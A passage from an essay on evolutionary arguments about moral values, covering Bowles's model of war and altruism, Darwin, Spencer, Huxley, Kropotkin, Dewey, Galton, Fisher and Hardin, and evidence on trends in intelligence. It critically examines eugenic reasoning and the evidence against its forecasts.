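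With those averages and very large groups, the formula gives a c* of about 0.09, so altruism could spread even if it reduced an altruist's expected offspring by 9%. For comparison, Bowles imagined a warrior who runs an extra one-in-five risk of dying in every war his side wins. Where war causes 14% of deaths, that risk would reduce his expected offspring by about 2.8%.

Bowles thought the best evidence would come from hunter-gatherers who lived close together and had little contact with farmers. He found it in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, where F among seven Aboriginal groups was only 0.04. The table gives his estimates of the largest loss of fitness to altruists at which altruism could still spread there.

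| People | Deaths due to war | Highest cost, groups of 26 | Highest cost, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 20.7% | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| Tiwi | 10.0% | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 2.9% | 1.5% |

The imagined warrior's disadvantage also depends on how common war is. Among the Anbara, the most peaceful of the three groups, it would be only about 0.9%, below both limits. His kind of courage could spread among the Murngin and the Tiwi too.

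These results are only as reliable as their inputs, and Bowles openly discussed the weaknesses of several. Archaeologists may be more likely to publish a skeleton with an arrowhead in it than one without, but many fatal arrows never touch bone. Researchers also struggle to tell whether a person died in a war or in a quarrel at home. In *Myths About the Evolution of War*, Glowacki describes the role of warfare in human evolution as among the most contentious topics in the field, with one side holding that war is ancient and the other that it is recent. The value of a is a guess, and c* is proportional to it.

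Langergraber, Schubert and colleagues (2011), in *Genetic differentiation and the evolution of cooperation in chimpanzees and humans*, objected that the genetic data behind Bowles's models included DNA that passes only through fathers or only through mothers, which can be a very poor guide to the rest of the genome. Many of the groups also lived too far apart to have fought each other. Using DNA inherited from both parents and human groups no more than 500 km apart, Langergraber and colleagues found smaller genetic differences between groups than Bowles had assumed. By their account, the lowest value of F he had considered was 0.022. With average deaths from war and very large groups, that value lowers c* from 9% to about 2.5%, slightly less than the warrior's cost. The genetic argument therefore survives with lower figures, but only by a small margin.

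Chimpanzees present a more awkward problem for the idea that lethal conflict between genetically distinct groups produced human altruism. They too raid their neighbours, and the share of adults who die this way may match or exceed that in traditional human societies. Langergraber and colleagues compared 18 chimpanzee groups with the human groups, using a measure of genetic difference they considered better suited to the question than F. The average difference was 0.076 between neighbouring chimpanzee groups and 0.040 between hunter-gatherer groups. For hunter-gatherers who spoke unrelated languages it was 0.085, not significantly different from the chimpanzee figure. If such conflict were enough to produce human altruism, chimpanzees should have it as well, so something else must differ between the species. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions two rival explanations of human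 cooperation, shared care of the young and the demands of finding food.

Collins raised another doubt in *Conflict and social evolution*, a blog post on Bowles's work, asking whether any society's wars went as far as eliminating the women of the defeated side. Bowles had converted his estimated deaths into an equivalent number of total defeats to keep the model simple, and did not claim that wars usually went that far. The objection still matters because, if the victors take in the women, the losers' genes survive and the two groups become more alike.

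Many of these difficulties shrink if the competing groups differ in customs rather than genes. A migrant brings her genes with her but can adopt her new neighbours' customs, so groups can exchange members and stay culturally distinct. In *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) compared the genetic and cultural differences between neighbouring groups and found selection on large groups more plausible for culture. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew measured 49 cultural traits in 759 people from herding societies in Kenya. The cultural equivalent of F ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between ethnic groups, but was at most 0.058 between clans and territorial sections of the same ethnic group.

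Bowles agreed that his model applies more strongly to culture, and said his results did not prove that war had produced altruism. The cultural version also fits Darwin's emphasis on praise and example. If a tribe honours its brave men and supports their children, bravery puts them at less of a disadvantage, and smaller differences between tribes are enough for it to spread. But bravery then spreads partly as a set of customs, which people can lose much faster than an instinct.

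### Protecting the weak

Darwin thought that the moral standard of civilized nations now depended mainly on approval, habit, instruction and religion, and that natural selection had little effect on it. He also thought that sympathy interfered with selection in these nations. People who lived by hunting soon lost their sick and feeble members, he wrote, whereas his own society built asylums, passed poor laws and vaccinated people who would otherwise have died of smallpox. The weak therefore had children, and he wrote that no one who had bred animals would doubt that this was "highly injurious to the race of man".

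Darwin's claim that the survival of the weak harms the human race is a strong one to rest on a comparison with livestock, and he offered no measurements of a decline in any human population. A few pages later he reported that civilized men had proved physically stronger than "savages" wherever anyone had compared them, and he credited better food and fewer hardships. Other influences had therefore more than offset any harm from the survival of the weak.

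Darwin nevertheless refused to recommend neglecting the weak. He argued that people could not suppress their sympathy at the urging of "hard reason" without damaging the noblest part of their nature. A surgeon can harden himself during an operation because he knows he is acting for the patient's good, but someone who abandons the helpless has no such excuse. Darwin also argued that neglect would do a great and certain evil now for a benefit that might never come. He concluded that society had to bear without complaint the bad effects of helping the weak. He hoped they would marry less often, though he did not expect much from this.

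Darwin's own evidence counts against the first reason. He had described people who were tender to their own tribe and cruel to strangers, so people can evidently withhold sympathy from outsiders without losing it for their own group. The second reason is better, but it depends on how uncertain the benefit is. A reader who was surer of the biological damage could accept Darwin's premises and reject his conclusion. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton, whose work he drew on in this passage, used the same worry to argue for controlling who has children.

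In Malthus's account competition for food destroys benevolence, but Darwin thought that competition between tribes had helped create it. A value that exists because it helped tribes compete may not last when the terms of competition change. Darwin's own example is aid to the helpless, which he described as mainly an incidental result of an instinct that had served the tribe, and which he believed now did biological harm. He was still confident that the social instincts would not weaken and that virtue would triumph, partly because he expected good habits to become hereditary. But in the same book he warned that progress is "no invariable rule", and that a nation whose reckless members multiplied fastest would decline.

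Bowles's figures give a rough idea of how fast such an instinct could fade. Without competition between groups, a disposition that reduces expected offspring by 3% would fall from 90% of a population to 10% in about 150 generations, or roughly four thousand years. Peace would threaten some virtues more than others. The warrior in Bowles's example has fewer children because he dies in battle, so his courage no longer puts him at a disadvantage when the wars stop. The dispositions at risk are those that still reduce a person's offspring in peacetime, such as generosity to people who will never be able to return it.

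## Huxley and Kropotkin: whether ethics must oppose evolution

Darwin hoped that good habits would become hereditary. Herbert Spencer, an English philosopher who wrote about evolution before Darwin published on it, based his whole theory of moral progress on that idea. He thought people strengthen a faculty by using it and pass the improvement on to their children. In a peaceful trading society, people need one another's goodwill, so they practise sympathy daily. He concluded that considerate conduct would come naturally after enough generations.

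Spencer also drew on Malthus, arguing in 1852 that population pressure forces people to become more intelligent and self-controlled. He believed that a more developed nervous system leaves the body less energy for reproduction, so births would eventually fall to the level of deaths. Competition would then end, having produced a better kind of person.

Spencer did not expect people to become wholly selfless. In 1879 he compared a society of pure altruists to a cluster of bodies that generate no heat and rely on their neighbours for warmth. The bodies would all go cold, and the altruists would have no pleasure to share because none of them would have any of their own. Spencer expected people to come to enjoy helping others much as parents enjoy caring for a child, and he thought the sense of duty would fade because nobody would need it.

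The argument's weak point is its reliance on the inheritance of acquired traits. *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism* (Leonard, 2009) describes Spencer as a leading defender of this idea in the 1890s, after the biologist August Weismann had reported that mice with their tails cut off do not have short-tailed young, which many people took as a refutation. If practice does not alter what children inherit, each generation has to learn consideration for others again, and a society that stops teaching it can lose it within decades.

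### The label "Social Darwinism"

Spencer opposed most state aid to the poor, and many readers now know him as a Social Darwinist. The historian Richard Hofstadter did most to attach that label to him, in *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944). Leonard reports that in a database of English-language journals, 11 articles used the term before 1916, 49 between 1916 and 1943, and 4,258 from 1944 to May 2007. The database also grew, but the share of articles using the term was still seven or eight times as high after 1943. Earlier writers had mostly used it for defences of war between nations or races, and had applied it to Spencer only twice.

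Leonard thinks Hofstadter was ambivalent. Hofstadter used "social Darwinism" to condemn free-market economics, but he also documented that many of the reformers he admired had used biology to defend eugenics, racism and empire. He called their position "Darwinist collectivism", a phrase few later writers adopted. The historian Robert Bannister, in the 1988 preface to *Social Darwinism*, asked readers to stop sorting people into Social Darwinists and others, and to study how people used the label in debate. O'Connell and Ruse (2021), in *Social Darwinism*, keep the term and ask whether Darwin or Spencer really originated the idea.

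The label "social Darwinism" does little to clarify the arguments about values. Spencer expected competition to make people altruistic, which is nearly the opposite of praising ruthlessness. Hofstadter himself concluded that Darwinism did not have to be a defense of competition or force, and that the anarchist Kropotkin's reading of Darwin was as logical as that of the free-market sociologist William Graham Sumner.

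### Huxley's two processes

Thomas Henry Huxley, a biologist and Darwin's most combative public defender, was a friend of Spencer's who came to reject his politics. *Jungle versus Garden*, a guide to Huxley's writings, traces the disagreement to an essay of 1871. In 1888 Huxley compared the animal world to a gladiator's show. *Evolution and Ethics, Revisited*, in The New Atlantis, quotes his statement that society differs from nature in having "a definite moral object". He went further in his 1893 Oxford lecture, "Evolution and Ethics", saying that society's ethical progress depends on combating the cosmic process. Some of the public thought he had given up his belief that human beings are part of nature. He answered them with a long introduction, the Prolegomena to *Evolution and Ethics* (1894).

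Huxley used "the cosmic process" to mean the continual change that produced the universe and everything in it. Among living things, its characteristic feature is a struggle in which the forms best adapted to present conditions survive. He insisted that "fittest" means only best adapted to those conditions, so if the northern hemisphere cooled, the fittest plants might be lichens.

Huxley called the growth of fellow-feeling into conscience the ethical process. He thought it began with affection between parents and children and with people's tendency to catch one another's emotions. He gave most weight to the fear of contempt, and thought that even a philosopher would probably feel some irritation at knowing that a street boy despised him. By constantly judging one another, he argued, people acquire a conscience that restrains their self-assertion.

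Huxley agreed with Darwin that tribes whose members stood by one another had outlasted the rest, so the ethical process began as a product of the cosmic process and still strengthens a society against outsiders. Within the society, the two processes conflict, because law and morals limit the struggle between members and hold back the qualities that would win it.

### The garden and the colony

Huxley's example was the garden outside his window in Sussex. A few years earlier, a gardener had replaced the gorse and native grasses on a newly walled patch of downland with fruit, vegetables and flowers. Outside the wall, the plants that survive are those that suit the conditions, whereas the gardener changes the conditions to suit the plants he wants. He gives them space and food, protects them from frost, and limits their number. He can also improve them by keeping the seedlings he prefers, which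 is how wild kale became cabbage. If he left, weeds and animals would destroy nearly all his work in a century or two.

Huxley then imagined English settlers landing in Tasmania and putting an administrator in charge, a being as far above them as they are above cattle. Scott Alexander later called a ruler with a similar job the Gardener. The administrator removes outside competitors, "whether men, beasts, or plants". He ends the struggle for existence between colonists by guaranteeing each of them a living, so that nobody need fear a stronger or more cunning neighbour, and by restraining aggression with laws. Houses, drains and medicine remove most other dangers.

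This success leads to overpopulation. Colonists who no longer starve, kill each other or die young have more surviving children, and competition for luxuries does not limit their number. The colony can expand for a time, but once it runs out of land, the administrator must get rid of the surplus people or let them fight over food, and the fighting will destroy the peace that made the colony possible.

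Huxley's argument is close to the one Malthus used against Godwin, but it starts from assumptions more favorable to the other side. Malthus's islanders start with no government, and a critic can blame their collapse on that. Huxley's colonists have laws and a nearly all-wise ruler from the beginning, yet their society still fails as the population grows. In both stories, population growth forces people to abandon their values.

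The administrator's peace also begins with violence. Huxley's plan starts by "extirpating" the island's inhabitants, which he treats as a practical step in setting up a garden. He does not mention that violence and disease had destroyed most of Tasmania's Aboriginal population within a few decades of British settlement in 1803. His model society applies its morality only to its own members and shows outsiders no mercy, the same limit that Darwin had found in the virtues of tribes.

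### Why not breed better colonists?

Huxley wrote that an administrator guided only by science would deal with surplus people as a gardener deals with surplus plants. The administrator would do away with the incurably ill, the infirm old, the weak and the excess infants, and let only the strong and healthy breed. Huxley called this the only radical cure he knew for overpopulation, but argued that no human society could or should adopt it.

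Huxley argued that nobody is competent to choose which people should breed. He compared humans breeding themselves to pigeons trying to do the job of Sir John Sebright, a famous breeder. He doubted that even the keenest judge of character could look at a hundred children under fourteen and pick out those who would grow up stupid, idle or vicious. Many qualities appear only under the strains of adult life, after people have already had children.

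Huxley also thought that much crime and poverty had nothing to do with heredity. He argued that the generosity admired in a rich man may ruin a poor one, and that the daring that makes a great financier can lead someone less fortunate to the gallows. He suggested that people who talked of eliminating the unfit should recall the one or two occasions in their own lives when they might easily have ended up among them.

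Huxley's most important objection is that people who train themselves to dispose of the weak have to suppress sympathy and regard for other people's opinion, the feelings that hold human society together. They will then have little to restrain them except calculation of their own interest. Darwin made a similar argument, but his own reports of people who were kind at home and cruel abroad weaken it. Those reports count less against Huxley, because the administrator's victims would be the colonists' own parents, children and neighbours.

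Having rejected the radical cure, Huxley had no other to offer. He did not discuss contraception or late marriage, although the English birth rate had been falling since the late 1870s. He concluded that pressure of numbers would always tend to bring the struggle back. He was less worried about the present. In his view most English people competed for comfort and rank, and at most a twentieth of them for life itself, so selection had hardly altered the national character since Shakespeare's time. (He remarked that this poorest group increased faster than the rich, but did not ask what would follow if that continued.)

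### The limits of self-restraint

Huxley thought that too much self-restraint could ruin a society as surely as too little. He reasoned that if he put himself in the place of a man who had robbed him, he would very much want to stay out of prison. A society that followed the golden rule strictly would therefore never punish anybody or resist an enemy. He wrote that people can obey the rule, even in part, only under the protection of a society that repudiates it. Without that protection, they must expect that "other people will be masters of the earth".

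Here Huxley describes one society replacing another. His remedy is a compromise in which people restrain themselves within their society but keep enough self-assertion to defend it. He does not say how much is enough, or what stops the amount from rising when a neighbouring society becomes more aggressive.

Huxley did not think anyone could settle the conflict between ethics and evolution permanently, because every child is born with the instinct of self-assertion and has to learn restraint. In the lecture he was fairly hopeful that intelligence and organized effort could improve conditions for longer than recorded history, though not forever. Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), was less confident. Huxley had proposed to set the small world of human society against the universe, and Stephen feared that society might "get the worst of it".

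### Kropotkin and mutual aid

Peter Kropotkin, a Russian prince turned anarchist then living in exile in England, thought Huxley had misdescribed nature. He began his reply to Huxley's 1888 essay in 1890. According to Critical Theory Library's *Mutual Aid* (2011), he published it as a series in the magazine *Nineteenth Century* and turned it into a book in 1902.

In *Mutual Aid*, Kropotkin (1902) recalls travelling through eastern Siberia and northern Manchuria as a young man. He saw a severe struggle for existence there, but it was against snowstorms, frost and floods. He looked for bitter competition between members of the same species and failed to find it, even where animals were plentiful. On the Amur river he saw thousands of deer fleeing deep snow gather from a vast territory to cross together where the river was narrow. When food ran short, the surviving horses and cattle were in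 such poor health that he did not see how such ordeals could improve a species.

Kropotkin found a theory for these observations in a lecture that Karl Kessler, a zoologist and dean at St Petersburg University, gave in January 1880. Kessler argued that besides the law of mutual struggle there is a law of mutual aid, which matters far more for the progressive evolution of a species. Kropotkin accepted that animals compete, but he held that natural selection favours species that find ways to avoid it, as when ants store food, birds migrate, and many rodents sleep through the winter. Sociable animals also protect their young better and live longer, which gives them time to gain experience.

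Kropotkin then followed mutual aid through human history. In the village community, families held land in common and helped one another with harvests and building. Medieval guilds bound craftsmen and merchants by oath. One early Danish guild required its members to help a brother whose house burned down or whose ship was lost, and required two of them to sit by his bed if he fell dangerously ill. Kropotkin also saw mutual aid in the trade unions and lifeboat crews of his own day, and regarded it as the origin of ethics. If he was right, ethical behavior extends a tendency that evolved, so ethics need not oppose evolution.

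Kropotkin's *Mutual Aid* makes a good case that a species or village whose members help each other can outlast one whose members don't. Its examples challenge the assumption that competition must reward selfishness. They don't show how often cooperation wins, because Kropotkin collected instances of mutual aid without counting them against instances of conflict. Huxley had also accepted the main point by 1894, describing beehives, families and early tribes as societies that arose because cooperation was an advantage in the struggle for existence.

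The two men differed more over population. Kropotkin argued that the worst years determine how many animals live in a region, so in ordinary years there is food to spare and little reason to compete. This may well be true of Siberia, but a bad year can still select for selfishness if animals that hoard or steal food survive it and generous ones do not. Huxley's colonists have also overcome frost and disease, the checks that kept Siberian herds small, so we can learn little about the colony from Kropotkin's deer.

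Kropotkin's evidence is weaker still on whether cooperation extends beyond the competing group, a difficulty he recognized. Like Darwin, he reported that tribes applied one set of rules to their own members and another to outsiders. He thought this "double conception of morality" had lasted throughout human history and that Europeans had made only modest progress in overcoming it.

Kropotkin did have examples of kindness to strangers. During the Algerian famine of 1867–68, he reported, Kabyle villages fed everyone who came to them, including 12,000 people in a single district, some of them from Morocco. This is evidence that people will help strangers, but not that competition rewards them for it. To support his theory, Kropotkin would have to show that villages gained, or at least did not lose, by feeding outsiders, and he offers no comparison with villages that turned them away.

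Kropotkin's history of the medieval cities also weakens his argument. He blamed their fall largely on centralized states, which conquered them and then suppressed guilds and village communities for three centuries. He added that the cities had weakened themselves by excluding newcomers and neglecting the peasants outside their walls. If so, some of Europe's most cooperative institutions lost to larger and more coercive ones, partly because they had limited their cooperation to their own citizens.

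### The gardener as part of nature

The American philosopher John Dewey (1898), in an article also called *Evolution and Ethics*, agreed with Huxley that a garden needs constant work but denied that the gardener works against nature. Dewey argued that the gardener uses one part of nature to control another. The plants may be foreign to Sussex, but the sunlight and water he gives them are as natural as the native gorse.

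Huxley had already conceded most of Dewey's objection. He agreed that human effort is part of the cosmic process and said that, if it was illogical for the process to oppose itself, he was "sorry for logic". He gave the example of a man trying to snap a string, whose arms pull against each other although both draw on the same strength. If Dewey had meant only that gardeners are part of nature, the two would have disagreed only about words.

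Dewey also argued that the unfit person is, for practical purposes, the antisocial one. Huxley had defined the fittest as those best adapted to existing conditions, and Dewey pointed out that for human beings these conditions include laws, customs and other people's expectations. Someone who robs his neighbours is badly adapted to them. Dewey added that selection continues in society but mostly works on actions. Education and public opinion encourage some kinds of conduct and discourage others, so this selection can happen within a single lifetime and does not require anyone to die.

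To show that kindness can be an advantage, Dewey imagined an early tribe debating whether to kill its sick and old in order to fight better. A leader advises against it, arguing that caring for the helpless will use up food now but will teach the tribe to plan ahead and make its members more loyal to one another than those of any harsher tribe. Dewey thought nobody could fault this speech if the tribe had some way to survive the immediate emergency. That condition is a large concession, since Malthus and Huxley were writing about emergencies. The leader also recommends kindness as a means of winning wars, which gives the tribe no reason to spare its enemies.

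Dewey's account of fitness explains why decent people often do well in a decent society. It is less reassuring where the society is cruel. In a slaveholding port, a slave trader may be thoroughly adapted to the laws and opinions around him, while an abolitionist may lose his living. Dewey could reply that fitness includes readiness for future conditions, and that slavery was going to end. But the trader may die rich before then, and Dewey needs a reason to expect conditions to improve. He found one in human foresight, which lets people reform their institutions deliberately and which Huxley also relied on when he praised the gardener.

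### Williams's defence of Huxley

Nearly a century later, in 1988, the American evolutionary biologist George C. Williams sided with Huxley but thought he had been too mild. Huxley had said that the cosmic process has no relation to moral ends. Williams argued that it is immoral, because natural selection regularly rewards conduct that people condemn, such as killing the infants of rivals.

Williams could draw on theories that Huxley and Kropotkin lacked. In the 1960s and 1970s, biologists explained much animal cooperation by showing that it helps relatives, who carry copies of the helper's genes, or that it brings help in return. On this view, Kropotkin's observations can be accurate even though his conclusion is wrong. An animal that feeds its sister's young is spreading its own genes, but selection does not favor sparing a stranger's young.

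A process without intentions cannot literally be wicked, so calling it "immoral" means little more than that its results are often terrible. Williams's claim about the origin of morality has more serious consequences. He regarded the human capacity for general benevolence as an accidental product of a process that normally works against it. Darwin and Kropotkin could hope that selection would support at least part of morality, because they thought selection had helped create it. If Williams was right, and if impartial kindness leaves people with fewer descendants, selection will tend to remove the disposition wherever it is heritable.

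## Galton, Fisher and Hardin: the prudent leave fewer descendants

More than a century before Williams, Francis Galton made much the same argument about prudence. Malthus, worried that people would have too many children, had urged moral restraint. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton did not object to this as long as every class followed it. But he expected only the prudent to follow it, while the imprudent married as early as before. After a few centuries, he wrote, the prudent would fall into "an almost incredible inferiority of numbers".

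If Galton was right, Malthus's remedy of late marriage breeds out the prudence it depends on. Galton repeated the argument in *Population*, a section of his *Inquiries into Human Faculty* (1883). He thought late marriage would relieve population pressure for a generation or two, until the children of the impulsive filled the space. The country would then be as crowded as before, with fewer prudent people in it.

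### Early and late marriage

In *Hereditary Genius*, Galton asked his readers to imagine two men, M and N, both aged 22. M marries at once and N waits until he is 33, and their descendants do likewise. By his figures, each generation of M's family is 1.5 times as large as the one before, and the family has 3.75 generations in a century. N's family grows by a factor of only 1.25 per generation and has 2.5 generations in a century. Over a century, M's line therefore multiplies by 1.5^3.75, or about 4.6, and N's by 1.25^2.5, or about 1.7.

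Early marriage also means that more generations are alive at once. Galton assumed that everyone dies at 55. M's sons then reach 22 six years before their fathers die, while N's sons reach 22 seven years after. This multiplies M's advantage by a further 40/27. The table gives Galton's results for two lines that start with equal numbers.

| Centuries | Living adults in M's line for each one in N's | N's share of the total |
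|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 2 | 10 | 9% |
| 3 | 26 | 4% |

(Galton rounded 40/27 up to 5/3, which is too high, but he had rounded other figures down and the errors almost cancel.)

Much of this effect comes from population growth. If each generation only replaced the last, N's longer generations would keep his line behind by a constant ratio of about 3 to 2. In 1883 Galton made what he considered a better estimate, using data on fertility at different ages. The statistician Karl Pearson recalculated it in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* and found that women who married at 20 would outnumber those who married at 29 by 985 to 12 after 324 years. He added that readers might well object to some of the steps.

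Galton's argument depends most on the assumption that N's descendants all marry late. If some of his grandsons marry at 22, they descend from him without sharing his habits. Galton thought that ability and temperament ran in families, and he spent most of his book trying to prove this for ability. But in a new preface to *Hereditary Genius* in 1892, he gave a reason to doubt his own conclusion. The children of exceptional parents, he explained, tend to be closer to the average than their parents are. He inferred that selection among ordinary variations could never permanently change a race, which would mean that late marriage among the prudent could not permanently ruin one. Geneticists later rejected the inference. The children of selected parents do fall part of the way back to the average, but their own children need not fall back further, so the effects of selection can add up over many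 generations.

Galton believed that Europe had already lost much of its kindness in this way. In the Middle Ages, he argued, men and women with a gentle nature had nowhere to go but the Church, which required them to be celibate. By leaving the rudest people to become parents, the Church "brutalized the breed of our forefathers". He gave no evidence that Europeans had become crueller, and he did not compare Catholic countries with Orthodox ones, where parish priests could marry. Monasteries are also an awkward example for him, because they recruited other people's children for more than a thousand years. A way of life can evidently last without descendants if it attracts enough recruits.

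He also described selection working in the opposite direction. He wrote that a restless man who "only works by fits and starts" could no longer earn a living in competition with steady workmen, and that such men took to drink or emigrated, leaving fewer children in England than men of domestic habits. Galton welcomed the disappearance of this "Bohemian" love of independence. If employers reward steadiness and steady men have larger families, competition for work favours a trait much like prudence. Late marriage is then not the only influence on the number of prudent people, and Galton did not try to weigh the two influences against each other.

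### Fisher on why civilizations decay

Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and of the mathematical theory of evolution, gave the argument a new mechanism. He devoted the last five chapters of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930) to human societies. Like Galton, he thought civilizations decayed because their ablest people had too few children, but he did not think ability or prudence was enough to explain why they had so few.

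Fisher got the idea from Galton's study of noble families. Peers often married heiresses for their money, and a woman usually became an heiress because she had no brothers. Galton suspected that these women came from infertile families, which would explain why so many of the marriages were childless. *R. A. Fisher, eugenics, and the campaign for family allowances*, by the historian Alex Aylward, describes how Fisher extended the idea to a whole society.

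If two shopkeepers have equal ability and income, but one has two children and the other has eight, the first can pay for a better education for each child and leave each of them half of the shop. His children are therefore more likely to rise in society. If low fertility is partly heritable, people who inherit it will rise along with people of unusual talent. The two groups meet in the upper classes and intermarry, and their descendants inherit both the talent and the low fertility. Fisher concluded that the population loses this talent as these families shrink or die out.

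Fisher was thinking of temperament as much as physical fertility. He thought that differences in how eager people are to marry and how they feel about contraception were partly inherited. In his account, talented people have fewer children because society promotes people from small families and the talented marry them. The talented need not want fewer children than anyone else.

Fisher used Pearson's records of a thousand mothers and daughters from the British peerage to show that fertility was heritable. Daughters who were only children had 2.97 children on average, and daughters from families of twelve or more had 6.44. For each additional child a mother had, her daughter had 0.21 more on average. For women and their paternal grandmothers the figure was 0.11, about half as much, as one would expect if the resemblance were genetic. Fisher estimated that heredity accounted for about 40% of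 the variation in family size.

Fisher then calculated how fast selection could work. If one type of person has twice as many surviving children as another and starts as 3% of the population, the two types are about equal after five generations, and the more fertile type makes up 97% after ten. He thought that selection this strong, nearly a hundred times what he expected among most wild animals, could noticeably change human temperament within recorded history.

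The figure for grandmothers strengthens the evidence for heredity. If each generation simply copied the size of the family it grew up in, that figure should be about 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.04, rather than 0.11. But a family might hand down an attitude to children through both sons and daughters, which could produce the same pattern as genes. Fisher argued that growing up in a large family could discourage a girl from having one as easily as encourage her, and he admitted that the estimate for grandmothers was subject to considerable sampling error.

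The forecast of rapid change is much weaker. On Fisher's figures, selection alone should have added about three quarters of a child to the average family in each generation (his heritable variance of 3.042 divided by the average of 3.923). Instead, British families shrank from about six births per marriage in the 1860s to just over two in the late 1920s. Changes in how people lived and what they wanted far outweighed any effect of selection.

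Fisher thought that selection through births could spread some good values as well as erode others. Where parents sometimes killed newborns, those who could not bring themselves to do it raised more children, so he expected tenderness towards infants to spread. He used this to explain why pagan writers had turned against abortion before the Roman Empire became Christian. Plato and Aristotle had recommended abortion, but Seneca praised his mother for never having had one. Fisher also expected economic ambition to weaken, because ambitious parents limit their families. Opinions did change in his historical cases, but philosophers and preachers can also change opinions, and he had no way to separate their influence from that of births.

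### Family allowances

Fisher reasoned that if society promotes infertile people because children are expensive, paying parents for their children should end that advantage. He found the proposal in *The Disinherited Family* (1924) by Eleanor Rathbone, a campaigner for women's rights who wanted the state or employers to pay mothers an allowance for each child. Rathbone aimed to reduce poverty and give women an income of their own. Aylward notes that Fisher reviewed the book favourably despite disliking its feminism, and invited her to address the Eugenics Society, a British organization that campaigned for selective breeding.

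Rathbone preferred an equal payment for every child, but Fisher insisted that allowances rise with the parents' income. A barrister spends more on a child than a bricklayer does, so an equal payment would remove the bricklayer's reason for having a small family but not the barrister's. Fisher's position is consistent if one grants that barristers make better parents of the next generation, but Rathbone's allies saw it as giving the most money to the families who needed it least.

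Fisher persuaded few people on either side. Many members of the Eugenics Society thought Britain was already overpopulated and opposed paying anyone to have children. In 1926 the society said that any allowances should be proportional to earnings, but it would not campaign for them. When Parliament introduced family allowances in 1945, it chose a flat rate of five shillings a week for each child after the first.

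### Contraception and conscience

Charles Galton Darwin, a physicist and grandson of Charles Darwin, applied the argument to the whole species in *The Next Million Years* (1952), which Time's *Science* column called "a bitter pill for people with faith in human progress". Darwin reasoned that before contraception, sexual desire was enough to produce children. Once people can have sex without having children, those who want children for their own sake leave the most descendants. If that wish is heritable, contraception will lower the birth rate for a time and then produce a population that does not care to use it. As Time summarized his view, only starvation would eventually limit population growth.

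Darwin later called the two types *Homo contracipiens* and *Homo progenitivus*, and thought the second might need hundreds of generations to replace the first. The American ecologist Garrett Hardin quoted him in the most famous version of the argument, *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Hardin asked the reader to picture a pasture open to all, on which every herdsman keeps as many cattle as he can. A herdsman who adds an animal receives all the proceeds from its sale but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing.

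Suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture. One more animal is worth £100 to its owner and does £150 of damage, which falls equally on all ten. The owner gains £100 and loses £15, so he adds the animal. If all ten do the same, each gains £100 and loses £150. Each herdsman would still be £85 worse off if he alone added no animal. Hardin thought parents in a welfare state were in a similar position, because they decide how many children to have while other people share the cost.

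Hardin argued that asking the herdsmen, or the parents, to restrain themselves for the common good would make matters worse in the long run. Some people will respond to the appeal and have fewer children, and others will ignore it and have more. If children resemble their parents in conscience, each generation will contain a smaller proportion of people who respond. He added that this resemblance could come from upbringing as well as genes. He therefore favoured "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning laws and taxes that bind everyone, including limits on the number of children.

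The pasture is a case of compulsion, since every herdsman profits from overgrazing, whatever he believes. The argument about conscience instead describes replacement. Hardin claimed that this argument applied to any commons, but that does not follow. A factory owner who voluntarily stops polluting a river may lose money, but he will not necessarily have fewer children than his rivals, and others may follow his example.

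Hardin's remedy, a law limiting family size, needs a majority that will accept it. If people who want large families are steadily replacing the rest, that majority will not last, so by his own argument the law has to come early. Commons can also escape ruin without central coercion. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented many whose users made and enforced their own rules.

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, show that replacement of this kind can happen through upbringing. They have large families and most of their children stay in the church, and they have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to around 400,000 now. But the world as a whole has not followed the course Hardin and Darwin feared. When Hardin wrote, women had about five children each on average, and they now have fewer than two and a half, mostly without the coercion he thought necessary. (Robin Hanson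 has since come to worry about low fertility itself, as a sign that modern culture is drifting away from what keeps a society going.) Darwin allowed hundreds of generations for the reversal, so two generations of falling fertility cannot refute him, but they do show that the number of children people want can change much faster than selection could change it.

### Did intelligence fall?

Psychologists tested the prediction of decline on intelligence because it is easier to measure than prudence or conscience. They knew that children from large families scored lower on intelligence tests than children from small ones. If the difference was inherited, average scores should fall, and several British researchers expected a drop of one or two IQ points per generation.

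In 1932 the Scottish Council for Research in Education tested almost every child in Scotland born in 1921, about 87,000 of them. In 1947 it gave the same test to about 71,000 children born in 1936. Scores were again lower in larger families, but the average had risen from 34.5 to 36.7 points out of 76. The rise was about a seventh of a standard deviation, and girls accounted for most of it.

Scores rose faster elsewhere. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, collected results from many countries and found that Dutch conscripts tested in 1982 scored about 20 IQ points higher than those tested in 1952. No genetic change could raise scores so quickly. The usual explanations include schooling, nutrition, smaller families and practice with tests.

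These results refute the forecast that performance would fall, but they cannot rule out a small genetic decline offset by a larger improvement in conditions. The forecast was also open to doubt because comparing children by family size leaves out adults who have no children. When Higgins, Reed and Reed included childless siblings in a 1962 American study, the tendency for people with lower scores to have more children largely disappeared. Large families may also lower children's scores by dividing the parents' time and money, in which case the parents' genes are not responsible.

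Average scores have since fallen in some rich countries. In data on Norwegian conscripts, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found that both the earlier rise and the later fall appeared between brothers, so the fall cannot be due mainly to a change in which families have children.

The most direct evidence of selection comes from Iceland. Kong and colleagues (2017) gave each person a score by adding up many genetic differences, each weakly associated with how long people stay in education. People with higher scores, especially women, had children later and had fewer of them. This held even among people with the same amount of schooling. Across about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 of a standard deviation per decade. Because the score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, Kong and colleagues thought the full decline could be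 two or three times as fast.

Galton and Fisher were right about the direction of change, at least for this trait in this country, but wrong about its pace. Even at three times the measured rate, the genetic average would take more than three centuries to fall by one standard deviation, whereas the Dutch scores rose by more than that in thirty years. The decline also depends on present customs, such as keeping young adults in education during the years when they might otherwise have children. A genetic tendency to stay at school is not the same as prudence or conscience, and nobody has shown that either of these is declining because conscientious people have fewer children.

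### Class, race and policy

The logic of the argument needs no ranking of classes or races. It applies to prudent labourers as much as to prudent lords.

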